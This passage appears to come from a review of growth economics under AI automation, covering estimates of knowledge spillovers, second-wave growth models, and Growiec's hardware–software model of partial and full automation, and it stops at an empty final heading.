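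Le Van and colleagues model the same two channels separately. Knowledge affects discovery directly, and it also raises output, which funds more research. If 1 percent more knowledge raised research budgets by 0.7 percent, and each extra percent of budget yielded 0.5 percent more discoveries, the indirect channel would add 0.35 to φ. The total could then be zero or positive even if the direct effect were moderately negative.

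Research productivity may also fall because, as research expands, it draws in people who are less suited to it. Fort and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Ekerdt and Wu in which this lowers average productivity only temporarily, since the share of workers moving into research cannot rise forever. Part of the past decline would then not be evidence of future decline. Bloom and colleagues partly account for this by measuring research effort through spending, which rises less than headcount when the added researchers are less gifted and earn less. This works only to the extent that pay tracks research ability.

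### Fewer ideas, or less growth from each idea?

Bloom and colleagues count ideas directly only for new drugs. Elsewhere, they mostly infer ideas from growth in productivity or yields, assuming that a given flow of ideas always produces the same percentage gain. Fort and colleagues drop this assumption and study separately how research produces ideas and how ideas produce growth. They measure ideas by patents, which they match to almost all American private firms with employees from 1977 onwards.

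Their data show the familiar puzzle, with research spending tripling after 1977 while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But the first link, from research spending to patents, did not weaken. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose, as did citations from other firms' patents and the number of breakthrough patents, meaning those whose text differs sharply from earlier patents and resembles many later ones. A 10 percent increase in a firm's research spending was associated with about 2.6 percent more patents at the start of the period and 4.8 percent more at the end. These are correlations within firms, not experimental results.

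Earlier work reached different results partly because it studied different firms. Patents per dollar did fall among listed companies, but these companies' share of American patents shrank from 63 to 55 percent over the period. Manufacturers' share fell from a majority to less than a third. A study confined to either group misses much of the newer research in software and services, which weakens the evidence that Bloom and colleagues draw from listed companies.

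The second link held up too. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and the connection was strongest in the latest years. But the growth that firms had in common, whatever their patents, size or age, declined and was especially weak after 2002. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* makes a similar case for a general audience and suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

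This moves φ less than the title suggests. Rising patents per researcher mean that φ is above 0 when knowledge is measured in patents. For φ to reach 1, patents per researcher would have to rise as fast as the stock of patents, and Fort and colleagues do not show that. Their result also does not contradict a φ of −2.1 when knowledge is measured in units of productivity. If each doubling of productivity takes many times more patents than exist today, researchers can produce patents faster every year while productivity growth slows. Patents are also an incomplete measure, since firms keep many inventions secret and the share of ideas they patent may have changed.

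The cause matters for any forecast. If regulation, weak competition or slow adoption has held growth down since 2002, a change in policy could reverse the slowdown, and the exponent estimated from past data is too pessimistic. Bloom and colleagues raise the possibility that established firms have shifted to defensive research, which protects their market position without adding much to productivity. Patrick Collison, a founder of the "progress studies" movement, has blamed red tape and changes in culture. Fort and colleagues offer a less hopeful explanation, that firms may now gain less from one another's ideas. Spillovers would then be weaker too, but in how firms use knowledge rather than in how they discover it.

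Direct evidence also supports the older view. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and working in larger teams. We would expect both trends if each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier.

### Second-wave models

Other economists accept the figures on growth and research effort but keep φ at 1. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, ten to each, and improve every product by 2 percent a year. If there are later 10,000 researchers and 1,000 products, each product still has ten researchers and still improves by 2 percent a year. Research productivity, measured as the growth rate divided by the total number of researchers, has fallen tenfold, although no product has become harder to improve.

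Philip Trammell explains these "second-wave" models in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a summary of his paper *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety*. Inventors need a monopoly on something to recover their costs, so a larger population develops new goods instead of concentrating on improving old ones. Each increase in variety raises living standards once, but lasting growth comes from steady improvement of each product, which a constant population can sustain.

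Bloom and colleagues studied single products such as corn and chips to test this idea, and found that research productivity fell there too. Trammell thinks this doesn't settle the question, for a reason Aghion and co-authors gave in 2025. When a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement. Research productivity would then fall within each product for as long as anyone studied it, while holding steady across the economy.

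Bloom and colleagues had noticed a related gap in their argument. Research productivity in creating new kinds of goods could be constant if the number of people doing that work had stayed the same while all the extra researchers went into improving existing goods. They thought this unlikely, because no model explained why a growing population would divide its researchers that way. Trammell guesses that ideas getting harder to find accounts for most, but not all, of the long decline in research productivity.

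Trammell also found a flaw in nearly all second-wave models. If ten researchers per product give 2 percent growth, then moving all 10,000 researchers onto 100 products would give each product 100 researchers and growth of 20 percent. Consumers would lose some variety, but in these models enough of the remaining goods makes up for that. Narrowing the range further would raise growth again, so the models, taken literally, imply that an economy could reach infinite output almost immediately by shrinking its range of products fast enough. It is hard to believe that every country and company has overlooked this.

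One second-wave model, which Alwyn Young published in 1998, avoids the problem while keeping an exponent of 1 on existing knowledge. In it, extra researchers on the same product add very little, so there is nothing to gain from assigning many of them to it. Trammell finds this plausible, since he doubts that any team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes.

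The predicted effect of automating research depends on the model. In semi-endogenous models, a shortage of research talent holds growth back, so machines that do research relieve the main bottleneck and growth speeds up dramatically. In Young's version, a large number of automated researchers would run into the limit on how fast anyone can improve a given product. Growth would still keep rising under full automation, as machines build more machines and slowly get better at it, but the rise could be gradual. Another possibility, which Trammell considers much less likely, is that the economy really has wasted most of its research on trivial variety. In that case, well-coordinated automated researchers could produce extremely fast growth even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of generations ago.

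The difference is even larger under partial automation. If second-wave models are right, a constant population could keep improving its products at a constant rate, which would produce balanced growth instead of the secular stagnation that Growiec's model predicts when φ is below 1.

### Software and AI algorithms

Algorithms are a natural place to look for stronger spillovers, since researchers can test and copy a better one at little cost. Cunningham and colleagues measure the efficiency of AI algorithms by how much computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. They then calculate

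return to research = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

When growth is steady, this return equals λ / (1 − φ). Their rough estimate is 1, because efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. The figure is about 0.3 for the whole American economy and 5 for chips. A return of 1 means that φ is 0 if no research is duplicated (λ = 1), or 0.5 if duplication is heavy (λ = 0.5).

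The estimate depends on which measure of algorithmic progress you accept. Cunningham and colleagues list several, and the table shows what each implies if research effort triples every year and there is no duplication.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | initial training of small models | 0.4 | −1.7 |
| 2.5 times | initial training of the largest models | 0.8 | −0.2 |
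| 3 times | initial training, without the split by size | 1 | 0 |
| 10 times | the whole development process | 2.1 | 0.5 |

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate it as the part of a model's improvement that extra computing power does not explain, much as economists estimate TFP. This method is accurate only if better algorithms help models of every size equally, but they have helped large models more. Some of the progress credited to research may therefore depend on growing computing power. If computing power stopped growing, further discoveries might have little effect. Better training data may also account for much of the apparent progress in algorithms.

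The other half of the ratio, research input, is no easier to measure. AI companies publish the size of their staff but seldom the number of researchers. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 percent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and only 10 percent into final training runs. But nobody outside the companies knows how total research spending divides between people and computers. No suitable price index exists, because computing gets cheaper every year while researchers do not. The mix is also changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so growth rates from 2024 may not apply to the way research is done now.

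### How far φ is from 1

Assuming no duplication, these calculations always produce a φ below 1 when growth is steady and research effort is rising, whatever the true cause. Finding the same result in many industries is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates share one method. The calculations would give a φ of 1 or more only if growth accelerated, or if it stayed steady with a constant research staff. Broadly defined cotton research is the only case in the table with a φ that high.

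A φ close to 1 also doesn't guarantee that growth will last. How quickly growth slows depends on 1 − φ multiplied by the current growth rate, so a fast-moving field can slow down quickly even if its spillovers are strong. If research effort stopped growing, the growth rate of chip density would halve in about 15 years, despite a φ of 0.8. Algorithmic efficiency triples every year and has a φ of 0, so its growth rate would halve in about 11 months. The growth rate of the whole economy would take about 24 years to halve, despite much weaker spillovers, because it starts at only 2 percent.

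The evidence thus supports a φ below 1 more strongly than it supports any particular value. The value matters a lot in an economy where people still do some of the essential thinking. After 50 years of constant research effort, growth that began at 2 percent would fall to about 0.65 percent if φ is −1.1 and to about 1.3 percent if φ is 0.5. If the second-wave economists are right, growth would stay at 2 percent, and studies of single products cannot rule out this possibility as long as new products keep replacing old ones.

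## What happens to growth if some essential work can never be automated?

Growth under partial automation fades if φ is below 1 and can continue at a constant rate if φ is 1 or more. Growiec derives both results from his hardware–software model, which also shows how far output can rise before the remaining human work limits it.

### The hardware–software model

Growth models usually divide inputs into capital and labour, but Growiec divides them by what they contribute, into hardware and software. Production requires physical action, which uses energy, and instructions for that action, which are information. Hardware is everything that performs the action, and software is everything that supplies the instructions. When a courier delivers a parcel, the van and the courier's arms are hardware, while the route planning and the steering are software.

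People and machines can each supply either input, hardware or software. An excavator replaces the muscles of people who dig with shovels, and a spreadsheet program replaces the arithmetic of office clerks. Growiec calls replacing muscle "mechanisation" and uses "automation" only for replacing thinking. Hardware and software are complements, just as a delivery needs both a van and directions.

The version of the model in *Industry 4.0* has three equations, for output, research and capital:

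Y = F( G₁(ζN, K), G₂(AhN, AψχK) )

new knowledge per year = Φ( G₁(ζN, K), G₂(A^φ hN, A^φ ψχK) ) − ωA

change in capital per year = sY − δK

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | output |
| F | the rule that turns hardware and software into output |
| Φ (capital phi) | the rule that turns hardware and software into discoveries |
| G₁ | total hardware, from people and machines |
| G₂ | total software, from people and programs |
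| N | number of people |
| ζ (zeta) | physical work per person |
| h | skill per person |
| K | physical capital, meaning all machines |
| χ (chi) | the share of machines that can run programs |
| ψ (psi) | the quality of the programs |
| A | the stock of knowledge |
| φ (small phi) | the strength of knowledge spillovers in research |
| ω (omega) | the share of knowledge that becomes useless each year |
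| s, δ | the share of output saved, and the share of capital that wears out |

The term AhN represents human thinking, which grows with knowledge, skill and the number of people. The term AψχK represents the work of digital programs, which grows with the number of machines because copying a program costs almost nothing. Knowledge multiplies only software, which includes both terms. In research, A^φ replaces A, so φ describes how much a larger stock of knowledge helps people and programs make new discoveries. Production and research each use a fixed share of every input.

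Growiec assumes that population, skill, saving and program quality all eventually level off, so only knowledge and capital can keep growing. He also assumes that people and machines are substitutes in physical work. In mental work, they are substitutes under full automation, where the elasticity of substitution inside G₂ is above 1, and complements under partial automation, where it is below 1.

### Why one human-only step is enough

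Programs and people can be complements, even though a program that does a person's job looks like a substitute for that person. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) explains this with a two-step task in which a machine can do only one of the steps.

Suppose an insurance office has ten employees. Each claim needs a written summary and a decision, and each step takes one person an hour. With five people on each step, the office settles five claims an hour. A program can also write one summary an hour, but only people can make the decisions.

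The first program frees half of one employee's time for decisions, and the office settles 5.5 claims an hour. Hiring an eleventh employee would have had the same effect, so at this stage programs and people are perfect substitutes. With ten programs, all ten employees spend all their time on decisions, and the office settles ten claims an hour. Ten more programs don't raise that number, but they would let an eleventh employee work only on decisions and add a full claim an hour, twice as much as at the start.

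The employees and the programs have become complements, although a program is still a perfect substitute for a person at writing summaries. In less rigid cases, where good summaries make decisions a little quicker, extra programs still add something, but less each time. Growiec finds the same switch from substitutes to complements in his model. The elasticity of substitution between people and machines is very high while people still work on both steps, then falls to the elasticity between the steps. Evidence from an early stage of automation can therefore show easy substitution even when a bottleneck comes later.

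### How high is the ceiling?

Growiec's model gives a limit on output when machines do their tasks in unlimited amounts and the rest of the work still needs people. Let q be the share of spending that initially goes to the human-only tasks, and σ (sigma) the elasticity of substitution between those tasks and the others. If the amount of human work in those tasks stays the same, then

highest possible output / initial output = (1/q)^(σ/(1−σ))

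At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the ceiling is 1/q. Unlimited machine output on tasks that account for half of spending doubles total output. If those tasks account for 90 percent of spending, total output rises tenfold.

| Elasticity between tasks | Machines can do tasks worth 50 percent | 90 percent | 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times initial output | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
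| 0.36 | 1.5 times | 3.7 times | 13 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 10,000 times | 100 million times |

The last row shows how much the ceiling depends on the elasticity. At 0.8, the ceiling is so high that it would hardly matter for centuries.

These ceilings are also too low if the people who did the automated tasks can move to the remaining ones. Suppose people did everything at first, for equal pay. If machines take over half of the work, twice as many people are available for the other half, and the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 rises from 2 to 4 times initial output. If machines take over 90 percent, it rises from 10 to 100 times. But Growiec notes that if the remaining tasks require skills that part of the population cannot acquire, partial automation could leave those people without work.

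As machines multiply, human labour becomes the scarce input, so wages and the labour share (the part of income that goes to workers) both rise. In the 2021 model, knowledge doesn't improve human work, so wages and output eventually reach a limit. In the full hardware–software model, knowledge makes each person's thinking more productive and can raise that limit. Lasting growth under partial automation therefore depends on whether research can keep knowledge growing.

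### Research capital as a second engine

Once there are very many machines per person, machines supply nearly all hardware, so hardware grows in proportion to K. Software then grows in proportion to AhN, the thinking that people do. Programs raise the total supply of software by at most a fixed multiple, even if they keep improving.

An example economy shows what follows. Hardware and software have equal weight in production and in research, with an elasticity of 0.5 in both. People save 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Units are such that machines supply K of hardware and people supply A of software. If k stands for K/A, the amount of capital per unit of knowledge, then at φ = 1

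growth rate of capital = 0.4 / (1 + k) − 0.05

growth rate of knowledge = 0.0242 × k / (1 + k)

The number 0.0242 makes research just productive enough for long-run growth of 2 percent. Changing φ or adding decay, with everything else the same, gives very different results.

| φ | Knowledge lost each year | Long-run growth rate | Long-run path of knowledge | Long-run labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
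| 1.5 | none | 6.2 percent | exponential growth | 72 percent |
| 1 | none | 2 percent | exponential growth | 82.5 percent |
| 0.5 | none | falls towards zero | grows with the square of time | 87.5 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.5 percent | zero | levels off at 22 times today's stock | 87.5 percent |

(The labour shares are higher than real ones, which are nearer 60 percent, because the example uses round numbers.)

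At φ = 1, more capital makes knowledge grow faster, and more knowledge makes capital grow faster. If k is 3, capital grows by 5 percent a year and knowledge by 1.8 percent, so k rises. If k is 7, capital doesn't grow while knowledge grows by 2.1 percent, so k falls. The two growth rates are equal when k is about 4.7, and the economy settles there. Output, capital, knowledge and wages then all grow by 2 percent a year.

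Growiec uses the term "dual growth engine" for a loop in which new knowledge makes people more productive, the extra output pays for more research capital, and better-equipped researchers discover more. Neither knowledge nor research capital could sustain growth alone. Researchers would eventually run short of equipment if the number of microscopes and computers stayed fixed, and extra machines would add less and less if knowledge stopped growing.

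This case has the same weakness as Romer's model, which also sets φ at 1. Doubling the population of the example economy raises its long-run growth rate from 2 to 3.8 percent. Growiec assumes a constant population, so this effect doesn't appear in his forecasts, but Jones's objection still applies to the past.

### Why growth doesn't explode when φ is above 1

In Jones's research equation, a φ above 1 leads to infinite knowledge in finite time, because discovery needs only researchers and existing knowledge. In Growiec's model, researchers also need machines. At a φ of 1.5, their productivity grows faster than the economy can build laboratories, until they have more ideas for experiments than equipment to run them. From then on, the number of discoveries per year is proportional to research capital, and further gains in researchers' productivity don't increase it.

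Capital cannot explode either, because it is built from saved output, and producing output still requires human thinking, which improves only in proportion to A. If capital ran far ahead of knowledge, the extra machines would produce little, and saving would no longer cover their wear and tear. Growth in the example economy starts at 2 percent, rises as research becomes easier, and levels off at 6.2 percent. The long-run rate is the same whether φ is 1.1 or 3, but the economy takes much longer to reach it when φ is 1.1.

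Growiec does not conclude whether growth at φ ≥ 1 would be faster or slower than in the industrial era, because the rate depends on the exact form of the two production functions. With φ above 1, technological progress is limited by how much research equipment people can afford. With φ at exactly 1, it depends on both equipment and the number of minds. In both cases, the labour share settles between zero and one, and wages grow as fast as output.

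### Why growth fades when φ is below 1

When φ is below 1, the shortage in research is the reverse. A^φ grows more slowly than A, so researchers' thinking falls behind the supply of machines, and adding laboratories helps less and less. The number of discoveries per year becomes proportional to A^φ times the number of people, which is Jones's equation with a constant research staff. Growiec's solution is that knowledge grows as a power of time:

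A is proportional to t^(1/(1−φ))

In the long run, every doubling of the time elapsed multiplies knowledge by 4 if φ is 0.5, by 2 if φ is 0, and by 1.25 if φ is −2.1. Technological progress continues, but its percentage rate keeps falling.

Research capital delays this outcome slightly. In the example economy, unlimited equipment could raise the number of discoveries by at most 21 percent, given the same stock of knowledge. With φ at 0.5, growth after 100 years is about 1.1 percent, compared with 1 percent in Jones's equation.

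Growiec also concludes that the labour share rises towards 100 percent when φ is below 1 and knowledge doesn't decay. In production, this is true only if machines never wear out. If machines last forever, people keep accumulating them even when knowledge grows very slowly, and human thinking becomes ever scarcer relative to machines. But if 5 percent of machines wear out each year, a slow-growing economy needs most of its saving to replace them. Capital then settles at a fixed multiple of knowledge, 7 in the example, and the labour share stops at 87.5 percent. In research, people's share of the income does approach 100 percent, because capital outgrows A^φ.

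### When knowledge also decays

If φ is below 1 and some knowledge becomes useless each year, growth eventually stops. Losses rise in proportion to the stock of knowledge, while discoveries rise more slowly, until discoveries only replace what is lost. Total knowledge, output and capital then stop changing, and labour and capital each keep a constant share of income.

Fading growth and growth that stops differ little for a long time, so people alive at the time would find it hard to tell which path their economy was on. In Jones's equation with φ at 0.5 and initial growth of 2 percent, growth after a century is 1 percent if no knowledge is lost and 0.8 percent if half a percent is lost each year. With that loss, the square root of the economy's knowledge takes 277 years to cover half the distance to its final level.

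When φ is 1, slow decay of knowledge lowers growth but doesn't end it. Losing half a percent of knowledge each year cuts the example economy's growth from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, and losing more than about 2.1 percent each year would stop growth. *Industry 4.0* treats decay as irrelevant when φ is 1 or more, which is reasonable only because Growiec thinks actual decay is close to zero.

### The earlier version of the model

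An earlier version of the model gives a much more optimistic result under partial automation. Growiec (2023), in *What will drive global economic growth in the digital age?*, lets knowledge multiply the whole output of research. Leaving out decay, the research equation is

new knowledge per year = A^φ × Φ( G₁(ζN, K), G₂(AhN, AψχK) )

Growiec returned to this equation in a talk in May 2025. The slides, *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth* (Growiec, 2025), list the results for exponents between 0 and 1. Secular stagnation occurs only if research uses no capital and the exponent is below 1.

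To see why, suppose that knowledge and capital both double. Growth can hold steady only if the number of discoveries per year doubles too. Take an exponent of 0.5 in each version:

| Research equation | Change in discoveries when knowledge and capital double | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, with research capital | 2.8 times | growth speeds up, then settles |
| Earlier version, without research capital | between 1.4 and 2.8 times, falling to 1.4 | growth fades |
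| *Industry 4.0*, with research capital | between 1.4 and 2 times, falling to 1.4 | growth fades |

In the earlier version, doubling knowledge doubles researchers' effective thinking, and the separate factor A^0.5 multiplies the result by another 1.4. Without machines, researchers must do all the physical work by hand. Better thinking does not speed up this work, so eventually only the factor of 1.4 remains. In *Industry 4.0*, the exponent replaces the ordinary effect of knowledge on thinking, and even plentiful machines cannot make up for the shortfall.

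The two versions differ less than their results suggest. The 2025 slides leave out negative exponents. With an exponent of −0.5 in the earlier equation, doubling knowledge and capital raises discoveries by a factor of 1.4 even with research capital, and growth fades as it does in *Industry 4.0*. So research capital rules out stagnation only if one assumes that knowledge helps researchers at least as much as it helps everyone else.

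Growth also depends on whether the human-only work is in research or production. According to the slides, fully automating research alone raises growth to the rate of a fully automated economy, even if people still do essential work in production. The equations in *Industry 4.0* give a weaker result. If programs can do all the thinking in research, the supply of research thinking grows with the number of computers. Growth then holds steady if φ is at least 0, rather than at least 1, as long as knowledge decays slowly. It still fades if φ is below 0, because production depends on knowledge that becomes too hard to find. An economy with a human-only task in production could therefore avoid stagnation if spillovers are moderately weak, but not if they are as strongly negative as Bloom and colleagues estimate for the United States.

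### What American data show

*Hardware and software* applies the model to the United States from 1968 to 2019. Growiec and his co-authors divide the hours worked in each occupation into manual and cognitive work. They count buildings as hardware and treat intellectual property, such as computer programs, as software. Equipment is harder to classify, so they assume that the more manual a job is, the less software its equipment contains. They admit this is a rough guess.

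They then choose parameters for the production function. The elasticity between hardware and software is 0.83, and the elasticity between human thinking and digital software is 0.36. In physical work, people and machines are perfect substitutes. With these values, the model divides average GDP growth of 2.71 percent a year as follows:

| Input | Its growth per year | Contribution to GDP growth | Contribution if the tasks within each job change over time |
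|---|---|---|---|
| Human cognitive work | 2.8 percent | 1.13 points | 1.14 points |
| Digital software | 4.8 percent | 0.75 points | 1.28 points |
| Physical capital | 2.8 percent | 0.64 points | 0.34 points |
| Human physical work | 0.8 percent | 0.17 points | −0.11 points |
| Unexplained | | 0.02 points | 0.06 points |

(The growth rates in the second column belong to the main version.)

Growiec and his co-authors calibrated the elasticities rather than estimating them statistically. They set seven parameters so that the model roughly reproduced three averages: GDP growth, the labour share, and the pay premium for cognitive over manual work. They also rejected values that made the labour share or the premium swing implausibly. Many other combinations might fit about as well. The chosen combination produces a premium of 17 percent, compared with about 10 percent in the data.

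The tiny unexplained remainder is not evidence for the model either, because the model-builders chose one of the calculation's assumptions to match GDP growth. They assumed that knowledge grows by 1.5 percent a year, and the calculation counts this growth as part of human cognitive work and digital software. This assumption accounts for about 0.6 of the 1.13 points from human cognitive work.

The last column shows a check using West German data on how the tasks within jobs changed over the decades. With these data, digital software overtakes human cognitive work as the largest contributor, and the assumed growth of knowledge drops to 0.7 percent a year. The two elasticities change little, to 0.83 and 0.39. This is mildly reassuring, but the check repeats the same matching procedure with different data.

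Taken literally, the calibration implies little gain from digital software alone. If programs had been unlimited and free in an average year of the period, the total supply of software would have risen by only 22 percent and, with the same hardware, GDP would have been about 12 percent higher. But if the elasticity of substitution between people and programs were 0.8 instead of 0.36, the supply of software would have nearly quadrupled. The severity of the bottleneck therefore depends on this elasticity, which nobody has properly estimated.

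The calibration also covers a period in which programs could do relatively few cognitive tasks. It supports the view that people and programs were complements up to 2019. Growiec expects the elasticity of substitution between them to change as automation advances, so a low value in the past doesn't show that some tasks can never be automated.

### Is stagnation a "highly restrictive" case?

*Hardware and software* calls the stagnation scenario "highly restrictive" because it requires two assumptions to hold together: full automation is impossible, and φ is below 1. Most estimates support the second assumption, so it isn't restrictive. The balanced growth scenario requires φ to be 1 or more, which is the less usual assumption.

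The phrase fits the earlier version of the model better, because stagnation in that version required research to use no machines at all, which is plainly unrealistic. But *Hardware and software* uses the research equation from the later version, in which a φ below 1 is enough for stagnation when automation is partial.

Growiec's case therefore depends on the first assumption holding forever for at least one task that firms cannot avoid by reorganising their work. He and his co-authors see no physical obstacle to programs doing any cognitive task that people can do. If they are right, stagnation under partial automation would last only until machines can do the final task. That might take ten years or several centuries, and the model does not predict how long.

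This analysis also assumes a constant population. If the population grows, the number of researchers can grow too, and economic growth doesn't have to fade even with φ below 1. If the population shrinks towards zero, income per person eventually levels off at every value of φ, including those above 1, because research machines have to come out of total output and a shrinking workforce can pay for fewer and fewer of them relative to the stock of knowledge. Birth rates are below replacement in most rich countries, so stagnation may require fewer special conditions than the term implies.

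The line between partial and full automation is also less sharp than in the model. Growiec points out that people can split a human-only task into smaller steps and automate some of them, so the part left for people keeps shrinking. Suppose the human-only share of all work halves every 70 years and people move to whatever remains. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling on output then doubles every 35 years, which permits growth of 2 percent a year. Growth would not have to fade, even though some essential work would always need people. New tasks that only people can do would counteract the fall in the human-only share, and Growiec leaves them out of his 2021 model.

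Growth can be fast for a long period before a fixed bottleneck limits it. If machines can do tasks worth 99 percent of spending, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, a 99-fold rise in the machines' output raises total output 50-fold. Over 30 years, that is growth of about 14 percent a year. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* examines this possibility by taking a model that Davidson published in 2023 and capping the share of tasks that AI can ever automate. Growiec's long-run results do not rule out such a boom, because they describe only the growth rate that the economy eventually reaches once the bottleneck limits it.

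## Why would full automation speed up growth, and by how much?

Under partial automation, an economy that keeps building machines runs short of human thinking to direct them. Full automation ends that shortage, because every new computer can run copies of the programs that do the thinking. In Growiec's model, growth then settles at

long-run growth rate = saving rate × output per unit of hardware − depreciation rate

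### How copied programs lead to constant growth

If programs can replace people in every cognitive task and the population is constant, human thinking becomes a negligible part of total software as computers multiply. Software is then proportional to A × K, where A is knowledge and K is machines. Hardware is proportional to K, because machines also do nearly all the physical work.

Suppose the economy doubles its machines while knowledge stays the same. Hardware doubles, and so does software, since the new computers run copies of existing programs. With twice as much of both inputs, output doubles.

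Growth in knowledge raises output per machine, but only up to a limit, because hardware and software are complements. A delivery van with perfect route planning still takes time to drive. Let a stand for the highest output per machine that unlimited software allows. As knowledge accumulates, output approaches a × K, and the saving equation becomes

change in capital per year = s × a × K − δ × K

Dividing by K gives a growth rate of s × a − δ. All three terms are constants, so capital and output grow at the same constant rate.

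The example economy saves 20 percent of its output, and 5 percent of its machines wear out each year. Under partial automation, each machine produced only 0.35 units of output a year because human thinking was scarce, so the economy grew by 0.2 × 0.35 − 0.05, or 2 percent a year. Unlimited software would raise output per machine to 2 units, and growth would settle at 0.2 × 2 − 0.05, or 35 percent a year.

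Growth accelerates only if output per machine rises. In an economy with capital of 300, output of 100, and the same saving and depreciation rates, capital grows by 1.7 percent a year at first, but that growth fades if the workforce is fixed. If machines could do all the work but were no more productive than before, output would stay at a third of capital, and growth would stay at 1.7 percent forever without any new knowledge, though this is slower than today's growth.

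### Earlier models of growth through accumulation

*Industry 4.0* cites Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli for this growth engine. They showed in 1990 that capital accumulation alone can sustain growth if the return on extra capital stays high enough. In models with only capital and labour, this requires the two inputs to be substitutes, though not perfect ones. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that the required elasticity of substitution may be well above 1.

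Long-run growth depends on how easily capital can replace labour. In the standard production function with equal weights on capital and labour, an elasticity of substitution of 2 means that output per unit of capital falls towards a quarter as capital becomes plentiful. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year, saving 20 percent of output eventually only replaces what wears out, and growth fades. Saving 25 percent gives lasting growth of 1.25 percent a year. If capital and labour are perfect substitutes, output per unit of capital never falls below a half, and the same saving rates give lasting growth of 5 and 7.5 percent a year.

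Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) applied growth theory to intelligent machines and concluded that growth could easily become ten or more times as fast if machines could substitute for human labour. The later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), describes the transition. Computers first do the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people, and wages rise because computers make the remaining human work more productive. Eventually computers do most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Hanson takes technical progress as given, whereas growth in Growiec's model comes from saving and building more machines.

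Hanson also included land, which is in fixed supply. Trammell and Korinek follow this approach in their review and show that growth then depends on steady improvements in technology, whose effect machines greatly amplify. If capital earns a third of income, each 1 percent of technical progress supports output growth of 1.5 percent. If machines take over all human work and land earns the remaining 5 percent of income, the same progress supports growth of 20 percent. With a land share of 10 percent, it supports growth of 10 percent.

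Full automation could also arrive without any improvement in robots. Technical progress elsewhere raises wages while the cost of building a robot stays the same, so a robot that is too expensive today eventually becomes worth buying. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, where a third of income goes to equipment, this happens when the value of equipment per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that can do a worker's job. For a $1 million robot, the threshold would be $500,000 per worker. This is why they think rapid growth is likely at some point, even if current economic data show no sign of it.

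### What happens to technology

Technology keeps advancing under full automation, but it no longer limits output. How fast it advances depends on φ.

If φ is positive, new knowledge makes research programs more productive, so the supply of research thinking grows faster than the number of machines. Laboratories and other equipment become the scarce input in research. The number of discoveries per year is then proportional to the number of machines, so knowledge eventually grows at the same rate as output.

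If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder, and research thinking stays scarce even as computers multiply. The number of discoveries per year is proportional to A^φ × K. If g is the growth rate of machines and output, then

long-run growth rate of knowledge = g / (1 − φ)

This is Jones's formula with people replaced by machines, which the economy can build. With output growing by 20 percent a year, knowledge grows by 20 percent if φ is 0 or more, by 9.5 percent if φ is −1.1, and by 6.5 percent if φ is −2.1. Even the lowest of these rates is more than three times the pace at which labour-augmenting technology has advanced since the Industrial Revolution.

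Output grows by 20 percent in all these cases. Spillovers hardly affect the long-run growth rate because knowledge improves only software, which is already plentiful compared with hardware, but they do affect how quickly the economy reaches that rate. Slow decay of knowledge makes no difference either, because the number of discoveries grows with the number of machines.

This result depends on Growiec's narrow definition of technology as instructions. A chip that does more calculations with the same energy counts as more hardware, even if building it required new discoveries. *Hardware and software* justifies this by arguing that physical work varies only in quantity, not quality. In the everyday sense, technology could still limit growth under full automation, because better machines also come from research.

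### Automating only production or only research

Growiec's earlier paper, *What will drive global economic growth in the digital age?*, finds that automating either production or research is enough to reach the full-automation growth rate. *The Economics of p(doom)* repeats this result. In both cases, hardware becomes the scarce input in production, but for different reasons.

If only production is automated, machines can start multiplying at once, without new discoveries, because existing programs can direct them. But people still limit the pace of discovery, so the programs improve slowly and output per machine takes longer to reach its ceiling.

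If only research is automated, people still do essential thinking in production, and growth has to come from making that thinking more productive. If the extra spillover in the earlier paper's research equation is positive, automated research makes knowledge grow faster than the stock of machines. People in production eventually become so productive that even a fixed number of them can direct all the machines, and hardware becomes scarce. In the example economy, knowledge would have to grow about 47 times as much as the stock of machines before growth reached 31 percent a year. Without the extra spillover, knowledge only keeps pace with machines, and growth settles below the full-automation rate.

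The 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's review is less optimistic about research. They find that automating production alone would robustly speed up growth and lower the labour share, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research alone may not have this effect. Their semi-endogenous model uses Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy, which implies that a 1 percent rise in research effort raises knowledge by only a third of a percent in the long run. In this model, automating research raises the growth rate of knowledge from a third to a half of the population growth rate. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, knowledge growth rises from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. If the population is constant, growth still fades even with research automated.

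This disagreement is about knowledge spillovers, which Growiec's earlier paper assumes are much stronger than Bloom and colleagues estimate. So as long as production depends on people, the strength of these spillovers still determines what happens to growth.

Automated research could still cause a temporary boom. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers worldwide. This computing capacity has doubled about every ten months over the past six years. A burst of discoveries could lead to earlier development of the machines that automate production, which would make the faster growth permanent.

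### How much faster?

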